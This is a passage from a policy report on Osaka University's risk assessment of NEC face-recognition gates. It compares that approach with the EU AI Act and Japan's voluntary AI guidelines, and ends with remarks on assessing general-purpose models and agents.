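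The people who would use the gates had little part in the scoring. The assessors came from fields including ethics, sociology, economics and pharmacy, and they interviewed the office running the project. They imagined the concerns of students, cleaners and patients, and recommended dialogue with the people affected as a countermeasure. This differs from the usual advice on privacy impact assessment, a procedure for finding a system's risks to privacy before it goes into use. In *PIAとは何か*, a seminar talk for the Japanese institute JIPDEC, Kikuchi (2021) says organisations should involve affected people from the preparation stage, to see the risks from several sides. Kikuchi also recommends publishing the results, advice that Osaka followed more closely.

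### Privacy impact assessment and the spread of the method

The Osaka method draws on ISO/IEC 29134, an international standard for privacy impact assessment, but covers a wider range of harms. Kishimoto (2024) traced how privacy impact assessments became established in other countries, where public bodies are the main users, in *パーソナルデータ利活用のためのリスクマネジメント（1）*, published two months before the face recognition assessment. In Japan they are largely voluntary for companies. A guidebook summary published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recommends them among the steps companies should take on their own initiative.

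Voluntary assessment is vulnerable at the first step, when somebody must decide whether a project needs one. *プライバシー影響評価（PIA）の実践と現実* (Ikeda, Kameishi and colleagues, 2022) draws on several years at a company that assessed more than 100 projects a year. Some project managers there skipped the assessment because they wrongly believed that their data was not personal information and that privacy law therefore did not apply. Ordinary staff training had not fixed this. The trigger at Osaka was not dependable either, since the assessment began when the right people happened to read a press release.

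The centre and the digital office have since begun meeting every two weeks, according to the ELSI Center's *年次報告書 2024* (2026), its annual report for the year to March 2025. Before the university launched digital student and staff cards on 29 January 2025, the centre listed the risks and reviewed the terms of use. This review was lighter than the assessment of the gates, but it suggests that the earlier assessment changed how the office works.

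NEC began trying out the ten questions and the assessment method in its face recognition business in April 2024. Kato, who develops biometric services at NEC, had explained the plan that January. Staff would apply the questions when developing new services and when handling orders from individual customers, and project reviewers would use them too. The checks could come earlier than they did at Osaka, while a sales team can still drop a proposal. It also means that NEC judges whether customers need the product it is selling them.

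Mitsubishi Electric, which makes industrial equipment and electronics, applied similar ideas to generative AI in a joint project with the centre from May 2024 to March 2025. Sekiguchi (2025), in *生成AI利活用におけるガバナンス・ELSIリスク対応に向けて*, describes weekly meetings at which company staff learned to identify risks by analysing data flows and the people affected. Most of their cases involved workplaces. In workshops, each group took the position of a different set of people, and participants found that the risks they saw in a system depended on whose position they took. For instance, a manager might see a tool that analyses workers' movements as a safety aid, while a worker might see it as surveillance. The team shared its findings with the departments responsible for such a tool and for an app that helps factories diagnose faults, and planned to turn the work into an internal guideline.

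The telecommunications company NTT started a project with the centre in July 2024. That October, NTT researchers and Kishimoto presented work on governance and privacy assessment for city data platforms. In February 2025, they presented work on applying an ELSI-based assessment to data platforms. Kishimoto also co-wrote *AI時代のパーソナルデータ利活用の勘どころ* (Tsujimura, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025), a note on the key points of using personal data, which he signed as the centre's director in October 2025.

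This record is better evidence that organisations find the method usable than that it prevents harm. The centre's annual report mentions no assessment of the gates after launch, and none appears to have been published by December 2026. NEC and Mitsubishi Electric do not seem to have published results from their trials either. It would be useful to know how often the gates reject registered users, how many people keep using cards and why, and what complaints the enquiry desk receives. The university could compare this information with the 2024 scores to see which of the 13 risks its assessors judged correctly.

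## The EU AI Act and Japan's guidelines compared, 2021–2026

Osaka University scored the risks of its face recognition gates, although no law required it to. The EU AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, makes risk assessment compulsory for some face recognition systems and imposes almost no requirements on others. Japan relies mainly on guidelines that carry no penalties. Kishimoto does not appear to have published a comparison of the two regimes, although he has worked on closely related subjects several times.

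On 21 June 2024 the ELSI Center co-hosted a symposium of the Society for Risk Analysis Japan on the risks of AI, from biometrics to generative models. The centre's annual report mentions a talk there about the Osaka gates by the researcher on secondment from NEC, but none by Kishimoto. He was one of the four editors of *Human-Centered AI* (Régis, Denis and colleagues, 2024), a collection for policy-makers, auditors and users published earlier that year, and co-wrote its introduction. Kodai Zukeyama and three colleagues wrote the chapter on agile governance in Japan, so that chapter is not evidence of Kishimoto's own view.

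The centre also backed webinars on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU Act, including one in July 2025 that the University of Tokyo (2025) reported in *ブリュッセル効果への対応*. This backing does not mean the centre endorsed what the speakers said. In March 2026, none of the ten newest titles in the Osaka University ELSI Center's *ELSI NOTE* series concerned the Act.

### Formal and substantive rules

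Kishimoto compared Japan and the EU on data protection at a March 2025 summit in Tokyo on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), where he gave one of the two keynotes. The summit drew 607 people in person and online, according to its co-host, Chuo University (2025). His slides contrast the formal rules of Japan's older privacy law with the "substantive rules" of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which stress proportionality and require weighing competing interests.

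A Swedish case illustrates the difference. In autumn 2018 a school in Skellefteå tested face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had signed consent forms from their parents, which might be enough to satisfy a formal rule. In August 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor under the GDPR. It held that pupils depend too much on their school for consent to be free, and that the school could have taken attendance in a less intrusive way.

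Kishimoto thinks Japan's law is becoming substantive and that this is unavoidable. His main example is the 2020 ban on "unjust" uses of personal information, on which he bases his case for self-assessment.

The slides do not apply this contrast to AI law, so doing so is an inference. Where an AI rule requires judgement, a firm cannot show that it has complied by pointing to a form, so the reason for self-assessment carries over. The contrast between Japan and Europe does not carry over as neatly. The EU AI Act starts with a fairly formal test, whether a use appears on a list, and requires substantive judgement only for listed uses. Japan's AI guidelines require judgement from the start, and no regulator enforces the result.

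### How the EU Act works

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four categories, which the legal scholar Susumu Hirano summarised in an August 2026 interview with JST:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice, for example inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
- High risk: strict requirements apply, for example to software that ranks job applicants or marks exams.
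- Transparency risk: people must know what they are dealing with, for example that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds almost nothing, for example for a spam filter.

A company that sells a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks and take countermeasures throughout the system's life, until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". It must also control the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For most listed uses, the company checks its own compliance, but an outside body must check biometric systems if the company has not fully applied the official European standards.

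The Act therefore contains much of the self-assessment that Kishimoto recommends, but it also lets the authorities demand the records and punish a firm whose assessment is poor or missing. Shigehara (2026), a researcher at a Japanese insurer's think tank, points out in *AI 基本法とソフトローで日本の AI 活用は進むか* that fines depend on worldwide turnover. The maximum is 7% of turnover or €35 million for a banned practice, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, including neglect of high-risk duties, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies.

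The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Ishikawa warned in *EU AI法* (2025) that they would affect many more Japanese companies than the duties on general-purpose models, which had started a year earlier. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, to December 2027. *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (Asahi Research Center, 2026) describes this as a concession to large technology companies and the American government. On 29 May 2026 the lawyer Nakazaki still wrote of the delay as a possibility in *ヨーロッパ・オセアニアの最新法制度動向* (2026), so anyone who has to comply should check which date became law.

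In August 2021 the Japanese business federation Keidanren (2021) objected to parts of the proposal in *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見*. It shared the proposal's aim of trustworthy AI but complained that the definitions of banned and high-risk AI were ambiguous. It wanted any new legal duties kept to the minimum necessary and a flexible way to revise them. The delay gives this complaint some support, since a detailed law is hard to apply on schedule. It also shows that legislators can amend a binding law before its main duties begin, so hard law is less rigid than its critics suggest.

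### How Japan's guidelines and AI law work

Japan's communications and industry ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines merged three earlier sets and drew on foreign models, including the EU AI Act, according to NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*. The current edition is version 1.2 (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI, 2026), dated 31 March 2026. The main text covers aims and principles, and a long appendix helps firms put them into practice. Oh-Ebashi (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, reports that the ministries keep updating the guidelines and are preparing a user's handbook and a chatbot to help firms apply them.

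The guidelines contain no closed list of high-risk uses. A firm considers how severe and how likely harm could be in the setting where the system will run, then matches its precautions to the result. It should also consider how society regards the use and its own experience with AI. It then follows the cycle of agile governance.

Suppose a wine shop and a hospital use the same language model, the shop to recommend bottles and the hospital to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A sensible manager following the Japanese guidelines would take far more care in the hospital. The EU Act leads to the same ranking, because emergency triage is on its high-risk list and recommending wine is not. But if the hospital's manager is careless, an EU authority can step in when the hospital or its supplier has neglected a duty under the Act. The Japanese guidelines offer no such remedy, although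 other law may, such as the rules on medical devices or negligence.

The AI Promotion Act of 2025 changed little of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* classes it as a "fundamental law", which sets principles and national policy instead of detailed duties. The government wanted to encourage investment, as Japan ranked only twelfth in the world for private spending on AI. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本のAI法制* (2026), the Act has no penalties, and only Article 7 of its 28 articles is really addressed to companies. That article obliges them to cooperate with government measures.

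One Asia Lawyers still warn companies not to assume that they can do nothing. On 19 December 2025, the government's AI headquarters adopted a guideline under Article 13 on the proper use of AI. Together with the AI Guidelines for Business, it fills the gaps in the statute. Shigehara expects the practical content to depend on what each industry works out for itself. On 14 July 2026, the cabinet approved a second AI Basic Plan, which promises "active and constant" review of the whole system, including the Act. The government has chosen soft law for now, but a later review could add binding duties.

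Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act* attributes the contrast with Europe to philosophical differences about the role of regulation. In practice the gap may be narrower, because firms do most of the assessing under both regimes. The regimes differ mainly in who decides that an assessment is necessary and what happens if nobody does one.

### The Osaka gates under both regimes

The EU Act does not apply to face-recognition doors on a Japanese campus, but it would apply if NEC sold the same system to a European university. How the Act treated the system would depend on how it recognises people. Ishikawa, Hattori and Sasaki (2025), in *顔認識に関する GDPR及び EU AI Act上の論点*, distinguish authentication, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, from identification, which searches many stored faces to work out who a person is.

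The Act's high-risk list includes "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The list excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm a claimed identity.

| How the door works | Likely position under the EU Act | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The user presents a card, and the software compares the face with that cardholder's photograph | Authentication, outside the high-risk list | Hardly any duties under the Act |
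| The user walks up and shows only a face, and the software searches all registered users | Identification, but arguably not "remote", because the user takes part | Open to dispute |
| The camera also searches the faces of people walking past | Close to remote identification | Probably high risk |

Kishimoto's slides do not show which method the Osaka doors use. The university offers the card as an alternative to face recognition, not as a first step, which suggests that the system searches its registered users. The assessors' 13 risks include bystanders being caught on camera. Filming passers-by is a privacy problem, but if the software also compares their faces with the database, the system could move into a different legal category.

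If the gates counted as remote identification, at least two competent people would have to confirm each match separately before anyone could act on it, so the gates would save the university no work. A public university would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the gates and notify the authority of the results. If the gates counted as authentication, the Act would not require such an assessment, but the GDPR probably would, because the system processes sensitive data about thousands of people.

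Under Japan's guidelines, the method of matching is one fact among several. The university would consider what could go wrong and how badly, as the centre did. This approach picks up harms that the EU list misses, such as the pressure on staff to sign up, which doesn't depend on whether the software searches one photograph or 30,000. But it requires somebody to decide to look, and at Osaka that happened only after the university had announced the system and a researcher noticed the press release. The EU Act's duties would apply without anyone making that decision, although the Act might classify the gates wrongly.

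### The dispute over soft law

In *AI規正論* (2023), Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, argues that Japan should stop its endless experiments with purely voluntary rules. His title replaces the usual word for regulation with one that sounds the same but means "putting right". He wants to overcome both resistance to hard law and reliance on soft law. Companies would still decide how to comply, but technical standards would in effect be compulsory when they sell an AI system or offer it as a service. A statute would provide the legal basis for the scheme, a new commission would oversee it, and its central element would be a Japanese procedure for checking that systems conform.

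Shimpo's plan would set a fixed point at which a firm has to produce evidence, which voluntary self-assessment lacks. Kishimoto made a similar argument about nuclear plants in 2018, saying that a third party should check the promoter's work. He does not appear to have commented on Shimpo's plan, so it is unclear whether he supports it. One weakness of the plan is that a product standard cannot easily cover what a customer later does with the product. For example, a conformity check on NEC's software would not have shown whether an Osaka manager was pressing staff to register.

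Hiroyuki Sanbe, a lawyer and invited professor at Kishimoto's own centre, has also called for government action. In his talk *Issues and countermeasures related to "Law and Ethics of AI"*, Sanbe (2021) noted that leading companies were adopting ethical principles and setting up internal controls, outside committees or both. He listed the fit between existing law and AI products among the unsettled questions. In February 2024 the news agency Kyodo ran an interview with him under a headline about the need for countries to take legislation seriously, according to his law firm, Atsumi & Sakai, in *The U.S. and Europe Are Strongly Conscious of Risks* (2024). That September the business newspaper Nikkei headlined another interview "Japan Must Respond Urgently", according to the firm's *With Europe and the U.S. Leading the Way in AI Regulation* (2024).

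On 1 March 2025, the day after the cabinet approved the bill that became the AI Promotion Act, the Asahi newspaper published a third interview with Sanbe. Its headline, reproduced in Atsumi & Sakai's *Is it true that AI regulations stifle technological innovation?* (2025), questions the usual argument against hard law. Sanbe speaks for himself in these interviews, so they are not evidence of what Kishimoto thinks, but they do show that people at the centre need not agree with the government's approach.

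For *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (2024), Ryo Ogawa interviewed companies, held group interviews with citizens and ran a survey. Both companies and citizens widely accepted that rules should be stricter where the risk is higher. Defenders of the Japanese approach can cite this as support for risk-based regulation, but it does not favour soft law in particular, because the EU Act is built on the same principle. Someone who accepts stricter rules for higher risks may also want those rules enforced with fines.

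A better defence of guidelines is that they can bind in practice. If a ministry makes compliance a condition of a grant or public contract, a company that needs the money has little choice but to comply, even though no statute requires it. Large customers can apply the same pressure through their contracts. But this pressure affects only organisations that want the money or the business. A firm that builds a risky system with its own funds and sells it to consumers can ignore the guidelines unless a law applies.

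The government has not ruled out hard law. In May 2024, a month after the first guidelines appeared, its AI strategy team drew up a discussion paper on AI regulation (AI Strategy Team, 2024). The paper has a section on when hard law should apply, and it treats developers of high-impact, high-risk AI separately from those who provide or use it, a distinction that matters most for general-purpose models.

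### General-purpose models and agents

Assessment by each user works best when the user knows what the system is for and can trace its data. A diagram in Kishimoto's March 2025 slides shows the steps from raw data through labelling and training to a prediction, and he specifies that it covers AI that predicts, recognises or classifies. A company that rents a general-purpose model sees little of this process. It did not choose the training data, and the supplier may change the model after the company has finished its assessment.

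Kishimoto's former employer, the research institute AIST, describes the same break from an engineer's point of view. In slides on the quality and safety of generative AI, AIST (2026) explains that engineers used to analyse the risks of a particular use and build software to suit it. Now they take a finished model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so their analysis no longer shapes the model. They can only protect the system from outside with guardrails, software that limits its inputs and outputs. AIST also worries that there is too little time to develop safety methods. It estimates that this took about 60 years for conventional software and 12 for machine learning, and that large language models may allow only about three.

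Agents, which choose and carry out their own steps, are also difficult to assess. The Osaka assessors began by drawing a diagram of how data moved through the gates, but nobody can draw a complete diagram for an agent that decides during a task which files to open and whom to email. A user can still assess the limits it places on an agent, such as whether the agent may send a message or spend money without approval. This is useful, and often only the user can do it, because the supplier does not know what the agent can reach inside each office.

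Even careful users can miss a risk they share. Suppose 1,000 organisations each estimate a 1% chance that their AI assistant will fail seriously in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten organisations have one each year. If all 1,000 use the same model and the fault lies in the model, none fail in most years, but about once a century they all fail together. Each organisation's estimate is the same in both cases, so adding up the estimates would not reveal the risk of them all failing at once.

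Somebody has to examine the model itself, and since August 2025 the EU Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. These duties make a user's assessment more useful by providing facts that the user could not find alone. They do not settle how to treat agents, which Nakazaki reports European authorities were still considering in May 2026. Japan's guidelines also address developers, but compliance is voluntary. Kishimoto does not appear to have said who should check a model that thousands of organisations share.
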